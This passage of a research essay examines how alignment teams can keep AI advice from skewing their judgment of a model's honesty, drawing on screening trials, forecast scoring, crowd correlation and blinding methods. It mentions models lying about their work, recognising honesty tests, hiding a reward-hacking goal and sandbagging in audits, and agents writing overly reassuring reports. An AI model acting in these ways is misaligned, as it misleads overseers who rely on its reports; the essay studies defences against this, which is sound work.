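A team can also choose something between the two. Berger and colleagues point out in the earlier paper that many AIs give a probability, so someone has to choose how high it must be to count as a flag. If the AI flags every case, a flag from either person is enough to raise an alarm, and if it flags none, both people must flag the case. A researcher could therefore keep the tree but treat the AI as flagging any transcript to which it gives more than a 10% chance of containing a lie, and adjust that threshold to suit the number of false alarms her team can handle.

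Breast cancer screening provides evidence on vetoes. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 15,356 women in Germany in which two radiologists and an AI read each mammogram separately, and a flag from any of them sent the case to a consensus meeting. The AI's flags led to the detection of ten cancers that both radiologists had missed, which increased the total found by 9.5%. They also sent 861 more cases to the meeting and led to 149 more women being called back for further tests.

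The AI also missed 13 cancers that radiologists had caught. Four of these were triple-negative, an aggressive type, whereas all nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a type that usually grows slowly. The numbers are small, but they show why average accuracy isn't enough to decide whether an AI can replace a person. An AI that catches more lies overall might still miss the most dangerous ones.

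Researchers can also let the AI raise an alarm but not clear a case. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), radiologists in Scotland finished their normal double reading of 10,889 women's mammograms before anyone saw the AI's opinion. The AI had flagged 1,345 cases that the radiologists had cleared. People reviewed these again, called back 55 women and found 11 cancers beyond the 106 found by routine screening. Most of the extra reviews took no more than 30 seconds. Reviewing a long transcript would take much longer, but the arrangement is attractive for alignment research because it gives the AI no chance to persuade anyone that something is safe.

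De Vries and colleagues also simulated a looser rule, under which the second reader skipped every case that the first reader and the AI had both cleared. With the AI set to flag cases readily, this cut the reading workload by 37% and missed none of the cancers that routine screening had found. But the three-year follow-up was not yet available, so they couldn't count the cancers that both the AI and the radiologists had missed, and the rule may be less safe than it appears.

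### What happens after a flag

A veto helps only if the people who investigate the flag take it seriously. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this investigation step with old mammograms from 45,602 women in England whose later health they knew. They replaced the second human reader with an AI and had pairs of experienced readers settle the disputed cases. Unlike the tree's tiebreakers, these pairs could see what the AI had marked.

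Before the pairs met, the first reader or the AI had flagged about a third of the cancers that doctors found only later, either between screenings or at the next one. After the pairs decided, only about 8% to 9% of these cancers were still flagged. The pairs overruled 93 correct alarms from the AI. Some of these decisions were understandable, because the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases that the team could check. The pairs also overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms. Overall, the AI arrangement did about as well as two human readers.

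Hiding the AI's answer from the readers might not have helped. Most of these cancers were so hard to see that the original human readers had missed them, and a blinded tiebreaker might well have missed them too. This is a general weakness of the tree, because a human tiebreaker will usually vote against an AI that can see something most people can't.

A better response to a flag is to look for new evidence. If the AI flags a transcript as a lie and the researcher sees nothing wrong, she could check the system's records or run the test again with different wording. She could also require anyone who dismisses a flag to write down a specific innocent explanation and how they checked it. The experiment by Beck and colleagues suggests that people lean towards whichever answer takes less work, so dismissing a flag should take more effort than passing it on.

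### Who should break ties

The tree's advantage over AI advice depends on the tiebreaker's skill. In the studies where Berger and colleagues could rank people by ability, someone of middling skill did 9.7 points better in the tree than with AI advice when the tiebreaker was among the best, but 3.3 points worse when the tiebreaker was among the weakest. Since most cases never reach a tiebreaker, a team can reserve its best people for that role.

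The tiebreaker's errors should also differ from the first person's. In the correlated example, the tree was right 76% of the time. If the tiebreaker were just as accurate but made errors unrelated to the first person's, the tree would be right 79% of the time. A colleague who helped design the researcher's tests probably shares her assumptions about what they measure, and one who has been discussing the results with the same AI may share its assumptions. Someone who has argued that models can easily recognise honesty tests would be a better choice, if that person is also good at reading transcripts. A second AI model would be cheaper, but might make the same mistakes as the first.

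### From transcripts to a verdict

The evidence for the tree comes from questions with two possible answers, one of which later proved right, for example because a laboratory examined the tissue or the police rearrested the person. "Did the model claim to have read a file that it never opened?" is also such a question, so the tree could plausibly help a team grade transcripts. But Bowkis and colleagues warn that even tasks that look clear-cut involve many judgment calls, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what a model did.

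"Will the model be honest in use?" is much less like these questions because its answer is a probability, so someone has to decide what counts as agreement. If the researcher says 60% and the AI says 90%, both think the model is more likely to be honest than not. Following a simple version of the tree, the researcher would record "honest" and consult nobody else, even though the two estimates differ by 30 points.

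It is also unclear whether a tiebreaker would help. Berger and colleagues found that the tree did worse than AI advice with explanations in three of 16 comparisons, all on the fake hotel reviews, which unaided people judged correctly only 51% of the time. Nobody knows how accurately researchers can predict a model's honesty from a set of tests. If researchers all make the same mistake, as Bowkis and colleagues fear, adding another researcher won't fix it. Even a colleague who hasn't seen the agent's report would be judging the 40 tests the agent chose.

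For the final verdict, it seems better to keep the separate judgments and drop the rule that agreement settles the matter. The researcher, a colleague and an AI could each write down a probability and their main reasons before seeing the others'. They should treat it as a disagreement if their probabilities match but their reasons don't. Comparing only conclusions would have missed that METR agreed with Anthropic's low risk estimate mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, a reason that will become less reassuring as the models improve.

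No experiment has tested this procedure on safety assessments, but it would at least show the team what to investigate next. Suppose the researcher puts the probability that the model is honest at 74% and the AI puts it at 90%, while the colleague puts it at 50% because she thinks the model knew it was being tested. A vote would go two to one for "probably honest". A third researcher could instead search the transcripts for signs that the model had recognised the tests, and rerun some of them in a more realistic setting. Until then, the team can use 50% as its working estimate for any decision where wrongly judging the model safe would be the worse mistake.

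## Can scored forecasts tell good AI influence from bad?

The researcher's note shows that she moved from 60% to 85%, but not whether she was right to move. Forecasters test this by stating a probability before and after getting advice, then scoring both once they know the answer.

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if false. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

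### Scoring a change of mind

Suppose the researcher's company releases the model and later establishes whether it was honest in use.

| The claim proves | Score at 60% | Score at 85% | Effect of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.16 | 0.0225 | 0.1375 better |
| False | 0.36 | 0.7225 | 0.3625 worse |

The move hurts her score more when she is wrong than it helps when she is right, so it helps on average only if claims of this kind are usually true. If *t* is the share that prove true, her average score improves when 0.1375*t* is larger than 0.3625(1 − *t*), that is, when *t* is above 72.5%.

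That is exactly halfway between 60% and 85%, and this is no coincidence. If she states a probability *q*, her expected score is

(*q* − *t*)² + *t*(1 − *t*).

She can't affect the second part, and the first is smallest when *q* equals *t*. So she can't expect to gain by stating a number she doesn't believe, and of any two forecasts, the one closer to *t* does better on average.

This also means that a shift can go too far and still improve the score. When the researcher audited her reasons, they supported only about 75%. If 75% of such claims prove true, her 85% will still beat her 60% by 0.0125 on average. The scores would show an improvement from the agent's report, even though the last ten points made her forecast worse. To catch this, she should also score the 75% she wrote in her second note before opening the summary. The agent's commentary then moved her to 85%, which helped only if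 such claims prove true more than 80% of the time.

Recording the AI's own probability is also useful. If the AI outscores her final forecasts over many questions, she is probably giving it too little weight. If her first forecasts outscore her final ones, consulting the AI is making her forecasts worse.

The researcher's final forecast comes after more thought as well as AI advice, so either could have changed its accuracy. To separate the two effects, she should pick some questions at random and spend the same time on them without the AI. She should also keep separate tallies for moves towards "safe" and moves towards "unsafe". The Brier score treats a false "safe" and a false "unsafe" alike, so an AI could improve her forecasts on average while still being too reassuring.

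### How many cases are enough?

One outcome is weak evidence of whether the report improved her forecast. If her original 60% was right and the report only inflated her confidence, her 85% will still score better 60% of the time. Over ten claims, 85% beats 60% only if at least eight prove true. An unjustified shift would pass that test about 17% of the time, and a fully justified one would fail it about 18% of the time.

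She needs about 90 claims to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that a justified move from 60% to 85% helped. She needs roughly 500 to tell whether the commentary's extra ten points helped or hurt. Both figures assume that the claims are independent. Ninety claims about one model provide less evidence than 90 independent ones, because a single hidden flaw could determine whether many of them are true.

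Forecasting tournaments have the same difficulty. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which describes a benchmark for AI forecasters, reports that 50 rounds provide only marginal statistical power. In spring 2026 Metaculus, a forecasting website, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of ten leading AI bots on 99 questions. The bots scored 1.25 points worse, with a confidence interval from 4.87 points worse to 2.37 points better, so the result doesn't show which team was better. In an earlier tournament, 93 questions were enough to show a difference because the professionals led by 20 points.

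One researcher could therefore find out within a few months whether an AI was making her forecasts much better or much worse. Detecting smaller effects would take a team that pools its scores, which works only if the members use the AI in similar ways.

### Why the forecast has to come first

People are bad at recalling what they thought before they learned an answer, so asking her afterward would be easier but less reliable. In a 1975 paper, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of obscure events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how the event had ended. Those people rated the reported ending as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. They were largely unaware that it had influenced them. That year, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also had people predict the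 results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union and later recall their predictions. When people believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had.

*Hindsight bias* would hide an AI's influence. If the model turns out to be honest, the researcher may remember being at 80% all along, so the report would seem to have changed little. If the model lies, she may remember serious doubts she never had.

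*Predict Science to Improve Science* (DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt, 2019) proposes that scientists routinely collect predictions of a study's results before anyone knows the results. Without such predictions, readers may find almost any result obvious in hindsight. Recorded predictions show how far a result departs from what experts expected, and they make a finding of no effect more interesting if most experts had expected an effect.

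Forecasters have already predicted the results of at least one AI safety experiment, a randomised trial of whether access to language models improves people's skill in a biology laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, predicted the results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology. Knowing a field evidently doesn't guarantee good forecasts about it, so a team that scores its forecasts has no reason to exempt senior members.

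Forecasting skill can improve with training. The Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers helped lead, entered thousands of volunteers in a US government forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015. It randomly assigned some of them to a training course of less than an hour, which taught habits such as starting from how often similar events have happened before. Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock (2016) found that trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than untrained forecasters' over four years. Because the tournament scored everyone, it is much better evidence for training than for scoring. Its questions also had clear answers, usually within months, unlike many alignment questions.

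### People who forecast with AI help

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial that scored 991 people's forecasts of six quantities about five weeks ahead, such as the number of refugees and migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December 2023. Everyone had a chatbot. One group used GPT-4 Turbo, told to reason like a superforecaster. Another group used the same model, told to be overconfident and ignore base rates. A control group used a weaker model that was told not to give forecasts.

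People with the good assistant had errors 24% smaller than the control group's. People with the deliberately bad assistant had errors 28% smaller, even though that assistant overestimated the number of refugees and migrants by 471% when asked directly.

Much of this odd result came from one question about Bitcoin, which many participants seem to have misunderstood. Without it, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the bad one by 29% compared with the control group. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model may have prompted people to think more carefully. The control group also used a chatbot, so the trial doesn't show that either assistant was better than no AI.

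Showing that an assistant is biased doesn't establish that consulting it makes someone's judgment worse. The autocomplete experiments measured how far slanted suggestions moved people's opinions, but no one could check those opinions against a later outcome to see whether they had become more accurate.

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a newer but much smaller pilot. Seventy-seven people in teams of three forecast events trading on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money and the price serves as a probability. Ming sorted those who had AI help into three groups by how they used it.

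| Forecaster | People | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the AI to check an earlier guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone (average of four models) | | 0.055 |
| Market price | | 0.035 |

The nine people in the third row, who used the model to check a view they already held, did worse than if they had said 50% every time. This is weak evidence against writing down a view before consulting a model, because Ming didn't assign anyone to a style, and people who seek confirmation may forecast badly anyway. Teammates also worked together, so the nine people could represent as few as three separate cases. Ming says they used the model to strengthen their reasoning instead of challenging it, which suggests that the problem was what they asked for. If so, a researcher who has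 written "60%" should ask the AI for the best reasons to think that number is too high and the best reasons to think it is too low.

Ming writes that the back-and-forth group "matched or exceeded" the market, but the group's average was slightly worse than the market's. Ming presents the study as preliminary and is preparing a larger, preregistered one.

### How good are AI forecasters?

How far a researcher should move towards an AI's forecast depends on how well the AI forecasts. On questions about politics, business and world events, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Metaculus's professionals beat the top ten bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that is not statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. *Artificial intelligence now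 beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that in September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July about the institute's own benchmark. But the benchmark's superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, and the institute estimates statistically how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AIs with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in the answer, but the institute also lists this caveat.

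Another problem is that some ForecastBench questions come from prediction platforms, and entrants receive the current market price. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, calculated in August that 442 entrants had done worse than the price they were given, and that none had clearly beaten it after adjusting for the number of entrants. An AI can therefore do well on these questions by staying close to a good crowd forecast, but there is no market price for a question like whether 40 honesty tests mean anything.

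*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) discusses two weaknesses in AI forecasting that matter more for alignment. The first is conditional questions, such as "If we add this training method, will the model lie less?" About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AIs did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts there told Alexander that AIs were probably still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

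The second weakness is in forecasting AI progress, which top human and AI forecasters have underestimated year after year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that an AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, and an AI then solved one. One miss on a 5% forecast is weak evidence, but repeated misses in the same direction are harder to dismiss. Some experts Alexander mentions don't think there is a problem. An agent that underestimates what current models can do might also be too sure that a model couldn't recognise a test.

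Before deferring to an agent about honesty tests, a researcher needs that agent's record on similar questions, which she will probably have to compile herself. She shouldn't defer to it on the grounds that some other system is good at predicting elections.

### Five colleagues and one model

Averaging several people's estimates usually helps because their errors partly cancel. The more their errors have in common, the less cancels. If *n* people make errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, their average is as accurate as the average of

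*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

fully independent people. (The variance of the average is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times what it would be with independent errors, so dividing *n* by that factor gives the number of independent judges with the same accuracy.)

Five researchers count as five independent ones if their errors are uncorrelated, but as only 2.8 if the correlation is 0.2 and about 1.5 if it is 0.6. At a correlation of 0.6, a group of any size counts as no more than 1/0.6, or about 1.7, independent researchers.

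Social influence can increase this overlap. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as the population density of Switzerland. Students answered each question five times, and some could see other people's estimates between rounds. These students' estimates converged and they grew more confident, but the group as a whole did not become more accurate.

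Those students knew whose numbers they were looking at. Five researchers who never discuss a model may still have all read the same agent's summary, and their manager could easily count their agreement as five independent opinions. WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* describes MIT research on a similar mistake by individuals. AI help can lower a person's accuracy if she doesn't realise the AI is repeating something she already knows. If the researcher has already counted the 40 passes, an AI that cites them again gives her no new evidence.

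Whether people who consult the same model really become more alike is less clear. Grant proposals with more AI involvement were closer to what an agency had already funded, but grant topics are not forecasts. Schoenegger and colleagues compared each group's median forecast to see whether the assistants had damaged the crowd's accuracy. Leaving out the Bitcoin question gives this pattern, where lower numbers are better:

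| Assistant | Average person's error | Error of the group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model that gave no forecasts | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Good forecasting assistant | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Deliberately bad assistant | 0.47 | 0.28 |

People with the bad assistant forecast more accurately as individuals than the control group, but their group's median forecast was nearly twice as far off. One would expect this if the assistant prevented some wild guesses but pulled everyone in the same wrong direction. Schoenegger and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about crowds, because they hadn't planned this analysis and the bad assistant's group had the best median of the three groups when the Bitcoin question was included. A research team still has good reason to score its median forecast before and after AI advice, because every member's score could improve while the median's gets worse.

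Having each colleague use a different company's model may not solve this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gave 568 old Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three models would count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. That is probably too pessimistic, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which includes luck. Two forecasters who correctly give every coin toss a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors on this measure, though neither made a mistake. The three models are also old, so the study shows at most that different brands do not guarantee independent opinions.

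Spiro then checked whether Metaculus's human forecasters had moved towards the AIs' answers after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. On 179 questions that were open both before and after, the crowd did move that way, but its movement towards the truth explained the shift. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The forecasts were also from early 2023, so they reveal little about people who now consult a model all day.

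An AI may be worth including in the group as long as it forecasts separately. Berger and colleagues cite research showing that people's decisions correlate more with other people's than with a machine's. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Abels and Lenaerts in which mixed groups of people and language models did better than groups of only one kind. The models were more accurate individually, while the people were more varied. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a weaker forecaster with different errors can add more than a stronger one that repeats what the group already has. Much of that benefit would disappear if everyone read the AI's answer before making their own forecast.

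The *Delphi method*, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, lets people learn from each other while limiting social pressure. Each expert privately gives an estimate, usually with reasons. A coordinator circulates the answers without names, everyone revises, and after two or three rounds the coordinator takes the median. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright counted 12 studies in which Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates, two in which they were less accurate, and two ties. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) also cites evidence that structured deliberation improves forecasts by teams of human experts.

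This seems to conflict with the Zurich experiment, possibly because the students exchanged only numbers, whereas an expert can learn something new from a good reason. An alignment team should hold the first round before anyone consults an AI, and can then include the AI's forecast as one of several in the second round. Giving each person a different batch of transcripts may also help, since the same survey reports that giving AI forecasters separate evidence reduced herding.

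The team should keep the first-round forecasts. In the laboratory forecasting project, participants' estimates of biological risk converged after they saw both the trial's results and each other's forecasts. The final estimates alone can't show how much of that agreement came from the results.

### When no answer arrives in time

Forecasts can be scored only once the answer is known, and researchers may never learn whether a model is honest in use. Undetected lies look the same as honesty, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that the first clear answer could be a catastrophe.

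The forecasts that do get scored are also a skewed sample. If the team's estimate is 50% and the company cancels the release, nobody finds out how the model would have behaved. The company therefore learns mostly about models that somebody thought were safe. Conditional prediction markets have the same problem, and must refund bets when the condition isn't met.

The practical substitute is to forecast something related that will have an answer soon. Here are three that the researcher could use:

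| Forecast | When she would know | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model will pass at least 38 of the 40 tests when she reruns them with new wording | Next day | Whether the tests measure honesty |
| System records will show no false claims about its own work in 200 new tasks that resemble real use | Two weeks | Whether the model recognised the tasks as tests |
| Reviewers will confirm fewer than five such claims in a random sample of 10,000 conversations after release | Three months | Lies that the reviewers miss |

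The closer a forecast is to her real question, the longer it takes to resolve, and the last one resolves too late to inform the release. But the first two can supply enough forecasts for scoring. AI agents make experiments less work to run, so a researcher might reasonably forecast five results a week, once before and once after reading the agent's analysis. In about four months, she would have both forecasts for 90 results.

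Replications are also good to forecast, because they test whether a finding is solid. Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) ran prediction markets on whether 41 published psychology findings would replicate, and the markets predicted 71% of the outcomes correctly. So researchers have some idea of which findings are weak before anyone repeats the work. If a researcher's replication forecasts get worse after she reads an AI's write-ups, the write-ups are probably making weak findings look strong.

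Scores on questions that resolve quickly are only a proxy for what a researcher wants to know. An agent could help her predict next week's test results very well while persuading her that a model that passes the tests will be honest in use. A bad record on quick questions is therefore a strong reason to discount an agent's views on the question she cares about, but a good record is a much weaker reason to accept them.

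She also needs to decide in advance who will settle each question and by what rule. For example, someone will have to judge whether "I reviewed the file" counts as a false claim when the model opened the file but read only the first page. If the agent that wrote the report decides this, it will influence the recorded outcome as well as her forecast, and her scores could improve even if her judgment doesn't.

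## What can blinded comparisons catch?

Anyone who decides whether a forecast came true or grades a transcript may favour an answer because of who gave it or because the team hopes for it. In a *blinded comparison*, people judge without knowing who or what wrote a text, or which result favours the conclusion the team wants. The team can also reveal information in a fixed order, so that people judge the evidence before they see anyone's interpretation of it.

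### Hiding who wrote a text

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) used blinded readers to find changes that writers had let through. In the main study, 1,501 UK adults each responded to three political proposals by rating their agreement from 0 to 100, listing their reasons and writing a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote its own version from the rating, the reasons or the paragraph, and the writer could edit that version until it reflected their opinion.

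Writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and their edits were usually slight. They preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time, and in about half of those cases they said it expressed their opinion better.

Other people then rated the paragraphs on 29 qualities without knowing that AI was involved. (The whole project had 2,939 writers and 11,091 of these blind readers.) AI help significantly changed the ratings on all 29. These are some of the average changes, on scales from 0 to 100:

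| What readers judged | Change with AI help |
|---|---|
| How informative the paragraph was | +23.4 |
| How optimistic the writer seemed | +9.6 |
| How clear the paragraph was | +9.5 |
| How confident the writer seemed | +7.8 |
| How extreme the writer's opinion seemed | +4.5 |
| How open the writer seemed to other views | −0.8 |
| How angry the writer seemed | −3.7 |

Readers also thought the AI-assisted writers were richer and better educated. The AI made writers seem more alike, too. For example, those whose own paragraphs had seemed unconfident gained about 18 points of apparent confidence, while those who had already seemed confident gained fewer than 3.

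Röttger and colleagues also asked the writers to describe themselves, and found that AI help made readers' impressions less accurate. A change in ratings alone wouldn't have shown this, since a clearer paragraph might convey a person's real confidence better.

On average, writers disliked the idea of AI making their politics seem more extreme. To test whether they accepted such text only because they didn't know about the problem, the team showed a pop-up warning to some of 669 new writers. In one version, they read that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme and writers less open to changing their views. Writers who saw a warning didn't edit significantly more often than the others, and they chose the AI's text about as often.

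Röttger and colleagues therefore doubt that ignorance explains the preference. Writers may accept the distortion because it comes with qualities they like. When the team selected AI drafts that would seem less extreme, the distortion fell by more than half, but the share of writers who preferred the AI's text also fell, from 59% to 49%. Those drafts also made writers seem less clear and confident. Still, the pop-up described only a general tendency, and a writer could believe it existed without noticing it in the paragraph they were reading.

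The models in this study date from 2025, and people may edit more carefully when their jobs depend on the text. But a researcher who lets an AI polish her assessment of whether a model will be honest can easily use the same method. She removes her probability from the polished draft and asks a few colleagues to guess it from the wording. If she believes 75% and they guess about 90%, the wording overstates her view. It helps to repeat this with her unpolished draft and different colleagues, since her own prose may overstate it too. Telling the AI to preserve her meaning may not be enough, since Röttger and colleagues tried a 113-word instruction to do so and it didn't significantly reduce the distortion.

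### Hiding which result the team wants

*Blind analysis* (MacCoun and Perlmutter, 2015) describes how Richard Feynman and other physicists noticed decades ago that new estimates of physical constants were often suspiciously close to the published values, given how imprecise the measurements were. Researchers look for mistakes when a number surprises them and tend to stop looking once they get the number they expected.

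*Blind analysis* removes this temptation by hiding the result until the analysis is finished. A program might add a secret number to the measurements or shuffle the group labels. The analyst can still find bugs and decide which data to exclude, but she can't tell whether a decision moves the result in the direction she wants. Once she has made every decision, the program reveals the real result, and she reports it whatever it is. Unlike preregistration, this lets her adapt the analysis to problems she finds in the data. Inside Higher Ed reports that the method is commonplace in several branches of physics.

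Suppose the researcher later compares the new model with its predecessor on another 40 honesty tests, and each model passes 34. She then notices that three tests are ambiguously worded. The new model failed all three, and the old one passed them. If she drops them, the new model's pass rate rises from 85% to 92% and the old model's falls to 84%. Dropping them may be reasonable, but she probably looked harder for ambiguous wording in the tests whose results disappointed her. She wouldn't have known which tests those were if the models had been labeled only A and B.

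*Flexible Yet Fair* points out that blinding an analysis takes at least two parties, one to disguise the data and one to analyse them. A short script can do the disguising. The agent that ran the tests is a poor adviser on what to exclude because it already knows which model is which.

Medical researchers have measured how much knowing who received a treatment biases assessors' judgments. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, collected 21 trials in which two sets of assessors judged the same outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. Only one set knew which patients had received the new treatment. Such trials usually measure benefit with the odds ratio, which is the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it. The unblinded assessors produced odds ratios that were 36% too favourable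 on average (confidence interval 4% to 57%). If blinded assessors found bad outcomes in 30% of treated patients and 40% of the others, a bias of that size would make the 30% look like about 22%.

A few judgments were enough to cause this bias. In the median trial, the two sets of assessors agreed on 78% of patients. Changing the verdict on a median of 3% of patients would have removed the bias, which is equivalent to about one transcript in a set of 40. Most disagreements between assessors roughly cancel out, so the bias comes from the few extra ones that all favour the same side. Agreement of 78%, or even 95%, therefore doesn't show that a team's graders are unbiased.

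Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, found no such bias on average. They compared trials with blinded assessors to similar trials without them, using 46 sets of trials with subjective outcomes. The ratio of the two groups' odds ratios was 1.01 (credible interval 0.86 to 1.18), where 1 means no difference.

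Moustgaard and colleagues' study covers many more trials, but trials without blinding may differ from blinded ones in other ways that hide a bias. Hróbjartsson and colleagues avoided this problem because both sets of assessors judged mostly the same patients. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a later review, also treats comparisons within a trial as more reliable than comparisons between trials. The bias therefore seems likely to be real for outcomes that require judgment, though it may not be 36% for transcripts. Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend that trials use blinding.

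### Blinded audits of models

Alignment researchers already use blinding to test their own methods for inspecting models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with the hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the system that scores a model's answers during training. Four teams that didn't know the goal then investigated the model, and three of them found it. The fourth team, which didn't find it, could only send the model prompts and read its answers, without access to its internals or training data.

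The organisers could score the teams because they had planted the flaw themselves. But an auditor who expects a planted flaw may search harder than one doing a routine check. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues, describes a harder test in which some models deliberately underperformed and others did not, and the auditors couldn't reliably tell them apart. A team that wants to know how often its auditors raise false alarms needs to include models with no planted flaw.

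### Revealing evidence in a fixed order

Some tasks require people to see information that might bias them. To decide whether a smudged fingerprint belongs to a suspect, a forensic examiner has to look at the suspect's print, and may then start to see its features in the smudge.

*Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) proposed a procedure called *linear sequential unmasking*. The examiner studies the print from the crime scene and writes down what she sees and how confident she is before she looks at the suspect's print. She can revise her notes afterwards, but within limits. A laboratory might cap the number of changes, or allow her to add features but not delete any. It might also require a blind review by a second examiner before she changes anything she had been sure of. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on working in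 this order partly because it had wrongly matched a fingerprint to an innocent man, Brandon Mayfield.

The researcher already does something similar when she writes a note before opening the agent's report. She could also adopt the limits on revision. If she marked a transcript "possibly a lie" and the agent's explanation changes her mind, she would write down why. If she marked it "certainly a lie", a colleague who hasn't seen the explanation would read the transcript before she changes the grade.

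The evidence that examiners need protection is stronger than the evidence that this procedure provides it. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes the only study of how firearms examiners check each other's conclusions. The odds that the second examiner disagreed were five times higher when they didn't know the first examiner's conclusion. The difference was larger when the first examiner had higher professional status than the second. Opinions from machines can have a similar effect. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports an experiment in which people thought two faces looked more alike when they had read that software scored them as similar, although the scores were random.

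An experiment on the order of evidence was less encouraging. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022) showed 252 people who work in death investigation photographs from four autopsies, each of a person with a single gunshot wound. Participants also received, before or after the photographs, a case history that pointed to either suicide or homicide. They gave a verdict after each step.

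| Case history suggested | What participants saw first | Final verdicts of suicide | Final verdicts of homicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Autopsy | 94 | 5 |
| Suicide | Case history | 59 | 20 |
| Homicide | Autopsy | 6 | 99 |
| Homicide | Case history | 4 | 82 |

The case history mostly determined the verdict in either order. Participants who saw it second changed 45% of their verdicts, compared with 16% when they saw it first. Looking at the physical evidence first didn't reduce the history's influence, and with the suicide histories it may have increased it, perhaps because participants then read the history last.

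Many participants left questions unanswered. The case histories were also often relevant, since a report that police opened fire on someone is good evidence about who killed her. Many of the people who changed their verdicts may therefore have been reasoning well. In the shopping experiment by Wang and colleagues, by contrast, an AI summary had less influence when people read it second. Nobody has tested which pattern holds for research reports, so the researcher should probably reread the transcripts after reading the agent's summary.

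It can also be hard to decide which evidence to examine first. In *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024) asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's police interview. The two most common answers, each given by about a third of them, were to read the transcript before watching the recording and to watch the recording first. Some called the recording the most accurate evidence, while others worried that the child's visible emotions would sway them.

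A later version of sequential unmasking recommends starting with the evidence that is most objective, most relevant and least likely to bias the reviewer. For the honesty tests, that suggests first reading the system's records of what the model did, then what the model told the user. The model's written reasoning comes third, because it may be informative but can also be persuasive. The agent's grade and explanation come last.

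### A protocol for the 40 tests

The researcher may suspect that the agent's writing style makes the test results look more reassuring than a person's account would. She can test this with matched pairs.

1. She divides the 40 tests into 20 groups of two. For each group, a colleague who hasn't seen the agent's report reads the transcripts and writes 200 words on what the model did and how far this suggests that it will be honest in use. The agent does the same from the same transcripts and instructions.
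2. Someone who won't be rating the accounts puts them all into one template, with the same headings and plain formatting.
3. A script gives each account a code, puts each pair in random order and stores the key.
4. Other colleagues, working separately, read each pair and choose the account that makes the model seem more likely to be honest. The majority choice counts as that pair's one vote.
5. After voting, the raters guess which account came from the AI and say what gave it away.
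6. Nobody opens the key until all the votes and guesses are in.

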